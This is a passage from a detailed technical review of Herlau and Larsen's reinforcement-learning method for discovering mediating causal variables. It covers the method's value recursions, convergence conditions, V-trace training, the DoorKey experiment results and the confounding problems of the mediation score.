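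This is good evidence that the recursions for v∞ and v₁ are right, but the test is easy. Herlau and Larsen point out that v₁(A) is more than the return of an episode that starts in B, since it depends on something that has not yet happened. But in an undiscounted TwoStage both numbers are 2/3, so a program that wrongly copied the value of B into A would also pass. With a discount rate of 0.9, v₁(A) would be about 0.527 and v(B) would be 0.625, because an episode that starts in A takes longer to succeed. The published updates for this run also don't include v₀, whose recursion in B would be zero divided by zero if the detector were exactly 1 there.

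### Conditions for convergence

Each of the new functions depends on others that the agent is still learning, so it isn't obvious that the estimates ever settle. Herlau and Larsen prove that they converge to the true values under these conditions:

- The discount rate γ is below 1.
- Φ(s) lies strictly between 0 and 1 in every state.
- The agent visits every state and takes every action infinitely often.
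- The learning rates satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, which means that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is an example.

The full version in Larsen's thesis also assumes finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. The tables can start from random values, and the agent can update all of them at once. If the agent could average over all next states instead of sampling one, the error would shrink by at least a fixed factor per round of updates in the long run.

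The proof uses contractions. An update is a contraction if applying it to any two different tables always brings them closer together, by at least a fixed factor. Repeating such an update leads to the same final table from any starting point. The four recursions all have the form

value of s = E[H + G × value of S′]

where H takes the place of the reward and G the place of the discount rate. An update of this form is a contraction if the average of G stays below some number less than 1 in every state. To describe how far the detector stays from certainty, let φ be a positive number such that Φ(s) always lies between φ and 1 − φ.

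| Function | G | Average of G |
|---|---|---|
| v | γ | γ |
| v∞ | 1 − Φ(s) | at most 1 − φ |
| v₁ | γ (1 − Φ(s)) v∞(S′) ÷ v∞(s) | at most γ (1 − φ) |
| v₀ | γ (1 − Φ(s)) (1 − v∞(S′)) ÷ (1 − v∞(s)) | γ |

The thesis gives γ(1 − φ) for v₀, but the other factors cancel and leave γ. Since γ is still below 1, the error does not affect the argument.

The last two rows assume that v∞ is already correct. Until it is, v₁ and v₀ move towards slightly wrong targets, but these targets converge because the errors in v and v∞ shrink geometrically. Dividing by v∞ can also turn a small error in v∞ into a large error in v₁ if v∞ is close to 0. Since v∞(s) is never less than Φ(s), it is at least φ, so the division magnifies the error by at most a factor of about 1/φ.

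For v₀ the divisor is 1 − v∞(s), and the proof in the thesis is less rigorous here because it assumes that v∞ never exceeds 1 − φ, which is false for long episodes. In the earlier example of a detector that gives 0.05 to every state, Z fails to occur in about 4.6% of 60-step episodes, which is below φ = 0.05, and this share shrinks as episodes get longer. The conclusion should still hold if episodes are certain to end, since Z then always has some chance of not occurring, but the guaranteed speed for v₀ would be lower than the thesis suggests.

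The guarantee is weak in practice even for v₁. φ has to be small because a useful detector stays very close to 0 in most states. With φ = 0.001, the error in v∞ is guaranteed to shrink by only 0.1% per round, and the division can magnify it a thousandfold. Guaranteeing that a magnified error falls from 1,000 to below 0.01 would take about 11,500 rounds. Herlau and Larsen acknowledge that their constants are worse than those for ordinary value learning. These are worst-case figures, and actual convergence can be much faster. In the two-state TwoStage with exact averages, the error in v∞(A) shrinks by 60% per round. Starting from 0, the estimate moves to 0.4, 0.56 and 0.624 as it approaches 0.667.

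The theorem doesn't cover that example or the published TwoStage run. Both use a detector of exactly 0 in A and exactly 1 in B, and the preprint's settings also have no discounting and a constant learning rate. The run converged anyway because the process leaves A with probability 0.6 at every step, which makes errors shrink toward zero even when Φ and γ don't reduce them. A constant learning rate normally leaves fluctuations around the true values, but at 0.001 these are minor.

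A more important limit is that the theorem assumes a fixed detector Φ. It covers estimating v∞, v₁ and v₀ for a given policy, with a separate table entry for every state. In the full method, the detector changes during training, and each change alters the correct values of all three functions. For DoorKey, Herlau and Larsen also use neural networks instead of a table and correct for experience from a different policy. The draft in Larsen's thesis leaves a convergence analysis with a learned Φ to future work.

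## Training the variable and the policies together

In the TwoStage test, the agent had to learn only value functions. In DoorKey, it starts with neither a detector nor a policy b. Policy b has no goal until there is a variable, and a variable's score depends on how often policy b makes it true. Herlau's preprint handles this mutual dependence with a loop, Algorithm 1, that improves every part a little on each pass. The draft paper in Larsen's thesis keeps the loop almost unchanged.

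### The training loop

Before the loop starts, the program sets up nine functions, usually neural networks:

- policy a and its critic
- policy b and its critic
- the four value functions v, v∞, v₁ and v₀
- the detector Φ

Each pass then has six steps:

1. The agent plays episodes with policy a and adds them to a replay buffer, a store of recent episodes.
2. It draws a sample from the buffer.
3. It trains policy a and its critic on the task's own reward, using a standard actor-critic method.
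4. It works out how much reward policy b would have earned in the sampled episodes according to the current detector, and trains policy b and its critic on that reward.
5. It moves v, v∞, v₁ and v₀ towards the targets that their recursions give for the sampled episodes.
6. It adjusts the detector to raise the mediation score.

The pseudocode ends with "until forever", so it has no stopping rule.

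Policy b never acts in this loop. It learns to open the door from episodes in which policy a happened to open it. This reduces the experience the agent needs, because the same episodes train all nine functions. Old episodes also stay usable when the detector changes, because the agent recomputes policy b's rewards on every pass. But if policy a almost never opens the door, the buffer holds too few examples to train policy b or estimate v₁.

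### Correcting for the wrong policy

The stored episodes reflect the behaviour of the policy that produced them. Policy a has usually changed since then, and policy b may behave quite differently, so a plain average over the buffer would describe the old behaviour.

The usual correction weights each stored action by how much more likely the policy in training is to take it than the policy that took it. Suppose that when the agent is at the door with the key, policy a toggles with probability 0.2 and policy b with probability 0.8. When policy b is trained on policy a's actions, a stored toggle counts 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times, and any other action counts 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 times. These importance weights give the right average in the long run. But a sequence of actions needs the product of its weights, and ten weights of 4 multiply to about a million, so a few episodes could outweigh all the others.

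V-trace, a method that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *IMPALA*, caps the weights. In their system, many machines play episodes and send them to a central learner, whose policy may be several updates ahead by the time it uses them. Herlau adapts the method to the form that all four recursions share, "value of s = E[H + G × value of S′]". The target for the state at step t is

V_t = v(s_t) + δ_t + c_t G_t (V_{t+1} − v(s_{t+1}))

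with δ_t = ρ_t (H_t + G_t v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t))

Here v is the current estimate, and ρ_t and c_t are the importance weight of the action at step t, capped at ρ̄ and c̄ respectively. The program works backwards from the end of the episode, so V_{t+1} is ready when it computes V_t. A reward at the last step can therefore affect the targets of all earlier states in one sweep, whereas single-step updates carry it back one state at a time. If the policy being trained also produced the episode, and both caps are at least 1, every weight is 1 and the target reduces to V_t = H_t + G_t V_{t+1}.

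According to Espeholt and colleagues, the cap c̄ affects only how fast and how smoothly the estimates converge. The cap ρ̄ also changes what they converge to, which is the value of a policy somewhere between the two. This intermediate policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

min(ρ̄ × probability under the acting policy, probability under the policy in training)

In the door example with ρ̄ = 1, this minimum is 0.2 for toggling and 0.2 for not toggling, so V-trace would evaluate a policy that toggles half the time instead of policy b, which toggles 80% of the time. With a cap of 2, the evaluated policy would toggle two thirds of the time, and with a cap of 4 it would toggle the correct 80%. The tables of settings in the preprint and the thesis omit both caps, so they don't show how large this bias was in the experiments.

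A second convergence theorem, proved in Larsen's appendix, covers these updates. It makes the same assumptions as the first, including a fixed detector, and also requires the policy in training to keep some minimum probability for the actions that the acting policy takes. The estimates of v₁ and v₀ then converge to biased values, and the bias disappears as the caps grow without limit. If all the functions use the same ρ̄, they describe the same intermediate policy, so the biased values are at least consistent with one another. The guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the average capped weight, so it falls as the policies diverge. In the door example, this average is 0.4 instead of 1.

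### A reward for making Z true

An actor-critic method needs a reward at every step, but Z belongs to the episode as a whole. Paying policy b the detector value Φ(s_t) at each step would not work. An agent that opened the door at step 20 and then stood still would go on collecting rewards until step 60, so it would learn to keep the door open for as long as possible rather than to open it reliably. Herlau uses this reward instead:

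r_{t+1} = Φ(s_t) × (1 − Φ(s_0)) × … × (1 − Φ(s_{t−1}))

This is a stick-breaking construction. The agent starts with a stick of length 1, and each state breaks off a fraction Φ of whatever remains. For an episode with three states and detector values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the rewards are:

| Detector value | Stick remaining | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.405 |

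Each reward is the probability that Z first comes true at that step, so the rewards sum to the probability that Z comes true at some point in the episode, which is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.955. With a perfect detector, policy b gets a reward of 1 at the first step where the door is open and nothing afterwards.

The sum equals the probability of Z only without discounting. Herlau's DoorKey run uses γ = 0.99, which gives a door that opens after 40 steps a value of about 0.67, so policy b also learns to open the door sooner. With γ = 0.999, as in Larsen's table of settings, the value would be 0.96.

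The reward also depends on the past, since it is smaller if earlier states have used up part of the stick. This doesn't change which action is best, because all future rewards shrink by the same factor. But while the detector is still vague, the critic is trained on different returns for the same state, and the state doesn't contain the information needed to predict the difference.

### How the detector learns

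The stored estimate of v∞(s₀) can't show how the score would respond to a small change of Φ, because it is the output of a separate network and doesn't move when Φ moves. The V-trace target does contain Φ. In the three-state episode, with all weights equal to 1, the backward sweep for v∞ gives

- 0.9 at the third state
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 at the second
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955 at the first

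A small increase in Φ in the third state raises the final figure by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times that increase. The factor is 0.09 for the second state and 0.05 for the first. Standard software calculates these derivatives and passes them to the detector's parameters. The targets for v₁ and v₀ contain Φ in the same way. The sweep has to be long enough, because a door that opens at step 22 would contribute nothing directly if the sweep covered only the first ten steps.

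When success is worth 1 and failure 0, giving a successful episode a higher probability of Z = 1 always widens the outcome gap, because it raises the average return with Z and lowers the average return without it. Doing the same for a failed episode narrows the gap. Training on this factor alone therefore moves Z towards success itself, as far as the detector can recognize success from single states.

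These derivatives can also become too small to be useful. If an untrained detector gives 0.5 to every state, less than a thousandth of the stick remains after ten steps, and a state at step 22 has almost no influence. If the detector's values are very near 0 or 1, they barely change when its parameters change. Herlau reports that the starting values were often extreme and that gradients, the lists of these derivatives, then tended to vanish. He rescaled each gradient to length 1, which keeps its direction but discards its size. Larsen also calls this step important in an appendix.

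### TwoStage with a learned detector

In a second TwoStage experiment, the detector had to discover group B, using one adjustable parameter for each of the six states. Since the process has no actions and thus no policy b, the objective was the outcome gap alone. Without discounting, "entered B" is the best possible answer because it gives an average return of 2/3 with Z and 0 without Z. No state offers a chance of success above 2/3, and the average return can't fall below 0.

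The detector learned to pick out group B. The ordinary value function converged quickly, but v∞ and v₁ could begin to settle only after the detector had settled, and v₁ again took longest. Herlau's run used 50,000 episodes in batches of 10 with a constant learning rate, and the estimates kept fluctuating. Larsen lowered the rate in two steps, from 0.003 to 0.0003, so that the plots would show reasonable convergence.

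The experiment confirms that gradients can reach the detector through V-trace targets, but it leaves out the hard part of DoorKey. The successful ending is not one of the six states, so the detector could not select success itself. The experiment also does not test whether an agent can bring about Z.

### The objective in the DoorKey runs

With both factors present, the score is nearly flat at the start of training. If the outcome gap and the rise in probability are both 0.01, improving the gap by 0.1 raises the score by only 0.001. An untrained detector has almost nothing to do with success, and if policy b starts as a copy of policy a, the rise is exactly zero. The program then gets no signal from the score even if it could easily improve the gap. Herlau and Larsen therefore train the detector on a surrogate objective:

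λ₁ × mediation score + λ₂ × outcome gap + λ₃ × rise in probability + λ₄ × entropy of Z

The separate terms let each factor improve while the other is still small. Besides the entropy term for Z, Larsen's draft mentions entropy terms for the two policies, which keep the policies trying different actions instead of settling on one too early.

Both documents print the second term as the probability of Z = 1 minus the probability of Z = 0 under policy a. This must be a misprint, since with the published weights it would favour a variable that is true in nearly every episode. Herlau also says that he obtained the TwoStage objective by deleting the other terms, which left the outcome gap.

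The DoorKey settings differ considerably:

| | 2020 preprint | 2021 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁, mediation score | 1 | 0 |
| λ₂, outcome gap | 1 | 1 |
| λ₃, rise in probability | 0 | 0 |
| λ₄, entropy of Z | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Order of training | All together, but policy b copies policy a for the first half | Policy a, then the detector, then policy b |
| Episodes | 50,000 | 10,000, then 5,000, then 5,000 |
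| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.001, then 0.01, then 0.00025 |

Because λ₁ was zero in the thesis run, the detector learned from the outcome gap and the entropy term, not by maximizing the mediation score, and it did so before policy b had any training of its own. The main text of the same draft says that the detector and policy b train by maximizing the NIE, but according to the appendix's figures, the score was only used to evaluate the variable afterwards. The preprint gave the score a weight of 1. For the first half of that run, however, policy b was a copy of policy a, so the rise was zero and the score could not influence the detector.

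This matters for the claim that the score rules out success itself as the variable. In the earlier invented figures, the outcome gap is 0.4 for "door opened" and 1.0 for "goal reached". With λ₄ = 0.1 and entropy in bits, the entropy term can offset at most 0.1 of that 0.6 difference, so "goal reached" still scores higher under the thesis objective. If training nevertheless settles on "door opened", that is probably because the detector can learn it easily, for instance because the grid encoding marks an open door directly. Herlau and Larsen have released their code, so it should be possible to check which weights produced the results in the 2022 paper.

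Larsen writes that some of the functions could be hard to learn, depending on how the networks were set up "and other tricks", and that the training procedure needs more research. Herlau noticed that the detector's gradient estimates seemed to vary more than the policies' did, and suggested giving each network its own learning rate.

### A moving target

When everything trains together, as in Algorithm 1, the variable that policy b is trained to achieve keeps changing. If the detector drifts from "key picked up" to "door opened", the recomputed rewards are correct immediately, but policy b's critic still estimates values for the old goal. The functions v∞, v₁ and v₀ are also out of date, and the detector's next update depends on them.

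The loop may also lock in an early choice. Policy b practises only the current variable and gets better at it, which raises that variable's score. Each candidate's score is defined using a policy b trained for that candidate, but the gradient measures only how the score would change with the present policy b. If that policy has learned to pick up keys, a small shift of the detector towards the door may appear to lower the score, even though a policy trained on the door would soon open it reliably.

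Neither convergence theorem covers this situation. A common approach is to update one part much more slowly than the parts that depend on it. Here, the detector would have to change slowly enough for the value functions and policy b to keep up. Even then, a proof would probably show only that the detector reaches a point where small changes no longer help, and the variable it has learned by then may not be the best one.

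Training in stages, as in the thesis, means that policy b has a fixed goal and the value functions evaluate a fixed policy a. But policy b's ability to bring about Z then no longer affects which Z the detector learns, even though the score was designed to account for that ability.

### From one variable to a chain

Larsen suggests finding several variables by repeating the search, with each discovered variable serving as the next outcome. If Z is the opening of the door, Herlau expects that the next search might find the key. In this second round, policy b becomes the baseline, and a new policy c learns to make the new variable Z′ true. The score becomes

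(P(Z = 1 | Z′ = 1, b) − P(Z = 1 | Z′ = 0, b)) × (P(Z′ = 1 | c) − P(Z′ = 1 | b))

Suppose policy b picks up the key in 90% of episodes and opens the door in 80%, while policy c picks up the key in 98%. The score for the key is then (0.80 ÷ 0.90) × 0.08, or about 0.071. Even if policy c picked up the key in every episode, the score would be only about 0.089. The better policy b gets at opening doors, the less the score can reflect the key's importance.

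The second round needs episodes played by policy b, which Algorithm 1 doesn't collect. It also needs seven more functions: policy c and its critic, four value functions and a detector. The method would need a way to keep the search from returning Z itself, which predicts the new outcome perfectly, and a way to end the search when no worthwhile variable remains. Mistakes in the first detector would carry over, because the second round searches for causes of whatever that detector responds to, even if that isn't the door.

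With a finished chain, the agent could follow policy c until it has the key, then policy b until the door is open, then policy a to the goal. Larsen thinks such sequences could help with planning and perhaps make the method more practical, but neither he nor Herlau reports an experiment with them.

A chain also assumes that the key affects success only through the door. This holds in DoorKey, but if the key also opened a chest containing a reward, the chain would miss the second path. Larsen's draft mentions mediation analysis with several mediators as an alternative to repeated searches, but he notes elsewhere in the thesis that identifying effects along selected paths requires much stricter conditions than identifying ordinary direct and indirect effects. Herlau calls building a full causal graph from several yes-or-no variables an open problem.

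## What the key-and-door experiment found

Herlau and Larsen tried the complete method, with a detector, two policies and a score, only on the DoorKey task. The evidence on whether training settles on a meaningful variable is much stronger than the evidence on whether pursuing that variable helps the agent succeed.

### The set-up

The draft in Larsen's thesis, which reports the same results as the 2022 paper, specifies the smallest standard grid, 5 × 5. The outermost squares are wall and the dividing wall takes up the middle column, which leaves a column of three squares on each side. The agent and the key start in one column, and the goal is in the other. A direct solution takes about a dozen actions, so the 60-step limit allows for many mistakes.

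The networks receive each square as a list of 11 numbers, each 0 or 1, that mark what is on the square and whether a door there is open. Another list gives the agent's direction. This simple "one-hot" encoding doesn't indicate which squares are neighbours, or that a key in one place is the same kind of object as a key in another, so the networks have to learn these things from experience.

Policy a was a network with one hidden layer, trained with A2C, a standard actor-critic method. It reached the goal in about a quarter of episodes, which is weak for such a small grid. Herlau says in his preprint that he chose not to tune the network further because the method assumes an imperfect baseline. If policy a opened the door every time, policy b could not improve on it.

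Herlau and Larsen repeated the training with ten random seeds, then ran the trained policies on 200 random instances of the task and counted how often Z came true and how often the agent succeeded. Because the published scores come from these simulated episodes, errors in the learned value functions can't inflate them directly.

The test instances were hardly new to the agent, though. The agent and the key can occupy their three squares in 6 ways, the agent can face 4 directions, and the door can be in at most 3 places, so there are at most 72 starting layouts for a given goal square. Policy a trained for 10,000 episodes. The test therefore measures performance in fresh episodes, but not the ability to cope with unfamiliar layouts.

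For comparison, Herlau and Larsen trained another detector to classify episodes as successes or failures by minimizing cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The probability that Z = 1 serves as a forecast of success, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If an episode succeeds, the penalty is about 0.1 for a forecast of 0.9 and 2.3 for a forecast of 0.1. The printed formula contains only the term for successes, so a variable that is always true would minimize it. Since the text describes an ordinary classifier, training presumably counted failures too. A separate policy b then learned to make Z true.

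### The learned variable and its score

"Causal learner" is Herlau and Larsen's name for their method. The figures after ± are standard errors over the ten runs, and the true average usually lies within two standard errors of the reported one.

| | Causal learner | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Return under policy a when Z = 1 | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.08 |
| Return under policy a when Z = 0 | 0.00 | 0.13 ± 0.03 |
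| Outcome gap | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| P(Z = 1) under policy a | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| P(Z = 1) under policy b | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.03 |
| Mediation score | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.011 ± 0.008 |

The causal learner found a variable, Z, that policy b could bring about much more often than policy a did. Z also appears to be necessary for success, since the average return was zero in episodes without it. The ten runs would include about 900 such episodes, assuming one episode per test instance.

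The score of 0.098 is nearly ten standard errors above zero. Herlau and Larsen also report that it differed significantly from zero in every run. This is plausible because, in a single run with 200 episodes per policy, chance would shift the score by about 0.02 in either direction.

They attribute the score's small absolute value to multiplying two small factors. If policy b had made Z true in every episode, with policy a unchanged, the score would have been 0.41 × 0.45, or about 0.18, the highest possible for this variable. The method achieved a little over half of that.

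The cross-entropy variable's score is indistinguishable from zero. The two probabilities in the table are equal, but the score isn't exactly zero because an average of ten products generally differs from the product of the averages.

Herlau's preprint reports an earlier experiment with 5 runs, 300 test instances and a limit of 120 steps. The causal learner's variable rose from 65% of episodes under policy a to 87% under policy b, and its score was 0.094 ± 0.012. The time limit and several training settings differed, so the similar score suggests that the result doesn't depend on one lucky configuration.

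### Why the classifier's variable was a poor target

Herlau and Larsen write that the cross-entropy variable separated good episodes from bad ones better than the causal learner's variable did, as one would expect of a classifier. The 2022 figures barely support this, since the gap is 0.43 (standard error 0.10) for the cross-entropy variable and 0.41 for the causal learner's. The preprint's figures support it better, with gaps of 0.57 ± 0.05 and 0.43 ± 0.02.

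Even so, the classifier's variable predicted success poorly in the 2022 runs. It was false in nearly four out of ten successful episodes. Predicting success whenever it was true would be right about 79% of the time, compared with about 76% for always predicting failure. A much better variable was available, because an agent in this grid has to stand next to the goal just before reaching it, and the encoding marks the agent's position directly. The gap also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs, so some of the ten classifiers may have been good and others almost useless.

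Training a classifier with cross-entropy does little to favor the open door. According to the table, 59% of the episodes with the causal learner's variable still failed, and cross-entropy penalizes a confident forecast of success in each of them. Training therefore favors features that distinguish those failures from the successes. Herlau and Larsen suggest that the classifier learned a combination of features that made a less suitable goal for policy b, whereas the causal learner identified a relatively stable feature of the environment.

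This could have happened in two ways. The combination may have included the layout, since an agent that starts beside the key is more likely to finish in time. Policy b can't change where the key is, so a variable based on the layout would predict success but come true equally often under both policies. In other runs, the classifier may have learned a variable nearly identical to success. Policy b would then have faced the same task as policy a, with no easier intermediate goal. Publishing the probability of Z for the starting states would help distinguish these explanations, because a layout variable is known before the agent moves.

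It's also unclear how much of the difference is due to mediation analysis. The settings in Larsen's thesis gave the mediation score no weight. If those settings produced the published table, neither detector received any information about what policy b could achieve. The causal learner's entropy term may also have contributed to the difference, since it favours an even split and the learned variable was true in 55% of episodes under policy a. A cleaner comparison would train one detector on the score, another on the gap and a third on cross-entropy, all with the same entropy term.

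### Was it the door or the key?

To find out what the variable Z meant, Herlau and Larsen drew two scatter plots in which each point represents an episode. The horizontal axis shows the probability that Z = 1. The vertical axis shows whether the agent opened the door in one plot, and whether it reached the goal in the other. Small random shifts keep the points from overlapping.

If Z means "the door was opened", the points in the door plot should gather in two corners, with low probabilities for closed doors and high probabilities for open ones. Herlau and Larsen report that Z correlates well with whether the door was opened and less well with the reward. The weaker correlation with reward makes sense because many agents open the door but fail to reach the goal in time. Herlau's preprint has a corresponding plot for the cross-entropy variable, which did not correlate well with whether the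 door was opened.

The paper has no plot for the key. Every agent that opens the door has already picked up the key, so only episodes in which the agent had the key but never opened the door can show whether Z represents the open door or the key. If Z meant "the key was picked up", these episodes would appear as closed doors with high probabilities. The paper gives neither a count of such episodes nor a correlation coefficient. The zero return without Z fits both interpretations, because an agent can't succeed without the key either.

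This gap matters because Larsen identifies the variable as the key in his closing discussion. The draft paper in his thesis has the same two tables as the 2022 paper and concludes that the variable was the door, so the disagreement does not come from two different experiments. Larsen may have summarized the result loosely, or some of the ten runs may have settled on the key and others on the door, which the averages would hide. The scatter plot supports the door more than the key, but a count of key pickups and door openings for each run would be stronger evidence.

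### Did the variable help the agent?

The combined policy, which follows policy b until Z becomes true and then policy a, can be compared directly with policy a alone. The returns from both experiments are:

| Experiment and variable | Mediation score | Policy a | Combined policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, causal learner | 0.098 | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 2022, cross-entropy | 0.011 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.01 |
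| 2020, causal learner | 0.094 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 2020, cross-entropy | −0.018 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.02 | 0.04 |

Herlau and Larsen call the 0.06 difference slight but count it as a performance increase. If the two averages are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.02² + 0.03²), or about 0.036. The gain is then only 1.7 standard errors above zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.13.

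The averages may not be independent, because both policies in a run share the same training history. If runs with a good policy a also tended to have a good combined policy, the gain would be less uncertain. The difference between the two policies in each run would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the averages.

The gain is 0.038 smaller than the mediation score of 0.098. The difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, although the score and the gain can also differ for causal reasons. The success rate after Z looks similar under both policies. If 41% of the combined policy's episodes with Z had succeeded, as under policy a, its overall success rate would have been 0.79 × 0.41, or about 0.32, compared with the measured return of 0.30.

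The 2020 results make it harder to attribute the improvement to the variable. The score for the cross-entropy variable was negative because policy b made the variable true slightly less often than policy a did. The combined policy still gained 0.04, almost as much as with the causal learner's variable, so something other than a rise in Z may have helped.

Extra training is one possible explanation for the gain. In the thesis version, policy b started as a copy of policy a and trained for another 5,000 episodes, while policy a stopped learning. Some of what policy b learned in that time could be useful regardless of its target. The cross-entropy comparison partly controls for this, because Herlau and Larsen trained all policies with the same settings. In the 2022 experiment, the causal learner gained 0.05 more than the comparison, but this difference has a standard error of about 0.04.

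### What a fair test of policy learning would add

Herlau and Larsen also tried to compare their method with the option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017. An option is a policy for part of a task and a rule for when to stop following it. Policy b with its switch at Z has much the same form, but the option-critic learns its options from the task's reward, without a causal criterion. The comparison failed because the learned options solved DoorKey no better than chance.

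This failure is weak evidence about which approach is better. An option-critic agent with a single option that never stops is essentially an ordinary actor-critic agent, and the ordinary agent in the same experiment succeeded a quarter of the time. A well-tuned option-critic agent should therefore have done about as well. Larsen's draft describes the result more cautiously, as a failure to find parameters that worked.

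A fair test would start with equal training budgets. For the thesis settings, the natural comparison is a policy trained on the task's own reward for all 20,000 episodes. If that policy also reached 0.30, using Z would not have improved performance, though Z might still be worth having for other reasons.

More runs would also help. Judging by the published standard errors, about 30 runs of each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.06 at the 5% significance level. Fewer might be enough if the policies were compared within each run.

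Stronger baselines could include a properly tuned actor-critic agent and an agent that receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, a common remedy for sparse rewards. Another useful comparison would be a policy trained with a hand-coded reward for opening the door. It would show how much this reward can improve performance, and how much of that improvement the method achieves when it has to discover the door's importance itself.

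The task's difficulty would also have to vary. On a 5 × 5 grid, a strong baseline may open the door almost every time, which leaves no room for a high score. On a 16 × 16 grid, a weak baseline may almost never open it, which leaves policy b too few examples. The method can only help between these extremes. Testing it on several grid sizes would show how wide that range is and whether it includes tasks that ordinary agents can't learn with more training.

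A limited search found no replications or later uses of the method from 2023 to 2026. The closest related work it found, by Ge and colleagues, also combines mediation analysis with reinforcement learning. It divides a treatment's average effect into immediate and delayed parts, then divides each part into direct effects and effects through a mediator. It does not train an agent to discover a mediator.

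The experiment should be easy to replicate because the grid is small and the code is public. A replicator would first have to check which version of the settings the code uses. For example, Larsen's supplement lists six actions, but the main text of the same draft gives five.

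## When the score is a causal effect and when it misleads

An agent can compute the mediation score for any yes-or-no variable, because the formula contains only averages and frequencies. The score equals the natural indirect effect only if the choice of policy Π, the variable Z and the return Y are causally related as Herlau and Larsen assume in their mediation diagram.

### What the diagram takes for granted

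For the score to be an indirect effect, these conditions must hold:

- Nothing influences both the choice of policy and what happens in the episode.
- Under a given policy, nothing influences both Z and the return.
- The choice of policy doesn't change some third thing, such as the agent's position, that then influences both Z and the return.
- It makes no difference to the return how Z came true.
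- Under policy a, every kind of episode sometimes has Z and sometimes lacks it.

Picking the policy by coin toss secures the first condition but none of the others.

Herlau and Larsen ask why anyone should believe that their method finds a causal representation. They reply that all causal conclusions rest on assumptions that observational data can't test. Researchers who start from predefined variables assume something about how the data arise, or train a program on many known causal systems. Herlau and Larsen assume the diagram, and they argue that this assumption and the definitions of Z and Y make Z a mediator. The draft in Larsen's thesis makes a stronger claim, that the method identifies causal variables by searching for whatever meets the definition of a mediating cause.

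The reply works for a single mediator named in advance. A researcher who studies homework can ask what else affects both homework and exam results, and defend a diagram for that one variable. A search tries many variables, and the same diagram can't be right for all of them. Since a confounder can raise the score, maximizing it may even favour variables for which the diagram is wrong.

### A button that does nothing

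In a hypothetical task, a button isn't connected to anything, and Z stands for "the agent pressed the button". Half of the layouts are easy and half are hard. In the easy layouts, the button happens to lie on the agent's path.

| Layout | P(Z = 1) under policy a | Success rate, with or without Z |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Policy a presses the button in half of all episodes, and 80% of those episodes have an easy layout. Their average return is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Only 20% of the episodes without a press have an easy layout, so their average return is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. The outcome gap is 0.3.

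Policy b learns to press the button in 90% of episodes, whatever the layout. The score is therefore 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.12, the same as for "door opened" in the earlier example. If this score were a causal effect, pressing the button more often would raise the success rate from 0.35 to 0.47, but the rate will stay at 0.35.

The layout is a confounder that the agent can see from the start, so the agent can correct for it simply by computing the outcome gap separately for each start state. Among easy layouts, episodes with and without a press succeed equally often, and the same is true among hard ones. Each gap is therefore 0, and so is the score.

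Herlau and Larsen's paper equates the pooled gap with the average of the gaps for each start state, although in the button example these are 0.3 and 0. Its description of training uses v₁(s₀), which suggests a separate gap for each start state. The test seems to use pooled averages instead, because the results table lists average returns with and without Z and doesn't mention start states. A single episode per random instance also couldn't yield a gap for each layout, because any one episode either has Z or lacks it. The detector may therefore have learned from one quantity while the published score measures another. The paper doesn't address the difference, so confirming it would require checking the released code.

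### Confounders that arise during the episode

Computing the gap separately for each start state doesn't help if the confounder appears later. Suppose that all episodes now start in the same state, and that a rock blocks the corridor after the first step in half of them. If the corridor stays clear, the agent presses the button with probability 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.6. If the rock blocks it, the agent presses the button with probability 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.1.

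This example uses the same numbers as the previous one but moves the random event one step later. It has only one start state, from which the expected return is 0.5 with Z and 0.2 without Z. The score is again 0.12, although the button still does nothing.

The modified Bellman equations would correctly compute the expected returns in episodes where Z occurs. Their extra weights shift the probability of each next state towards what is likely if Z is going to occur. Given that the agent will press the button, the corridor is clear with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The causal question is what return the agent would get if someone made it press the button. Forcing the press would not move the rock, so the corridor would still be clear with probability 0.5.

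DoorKey has no falling rocks, but its agent chooses actions partly at random. An agent that spends its first 30 steps turning around in a corner has less time to open the door and reach the goal. Lost time is therefore a confounder, and it probably makes the outcome gap larger than the effect of an open door. It can't make opening the door look useful when it is harmful, because the agent can't succeed without opening it. If a variable isn't necessary for success, though, confounding could make it look useful when it is harmful.

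A simple experiment can expose many of these errors. If we choose between policy a and the combined policy by coin toss, the difference in average return is the total effect of the choice, whatever Z means. In both button examples this difference is zero, provided that pressing the button takes no time, so the score of 0.12 would look suspicious. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the choice of policy can also have a direct effect. That effect can make a correct score differ from the total effect, or it can cancel out a confounder so that a wrong score matches. In the DoorKey experiment, the gain of 0.06 and the score of 0.098 were too imprecise to tell apart.

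A more direct test would intervene on Z itself. In a simulator, a researcher could pause an episode, change the door from closed to open, and let policy a continue. But the researcher would have to decide when to open the door, where the agent should be standing, and whether it should already have the key.

### Different ways of making Z true

Setting Z to the value it would have had under policy b has a clear meaning only if all ways of making Z true are equally good. This condition fails when Z is "smoked at some time during the study", because a single cigarette and a daily pack both make Z true but are not equally harmful.

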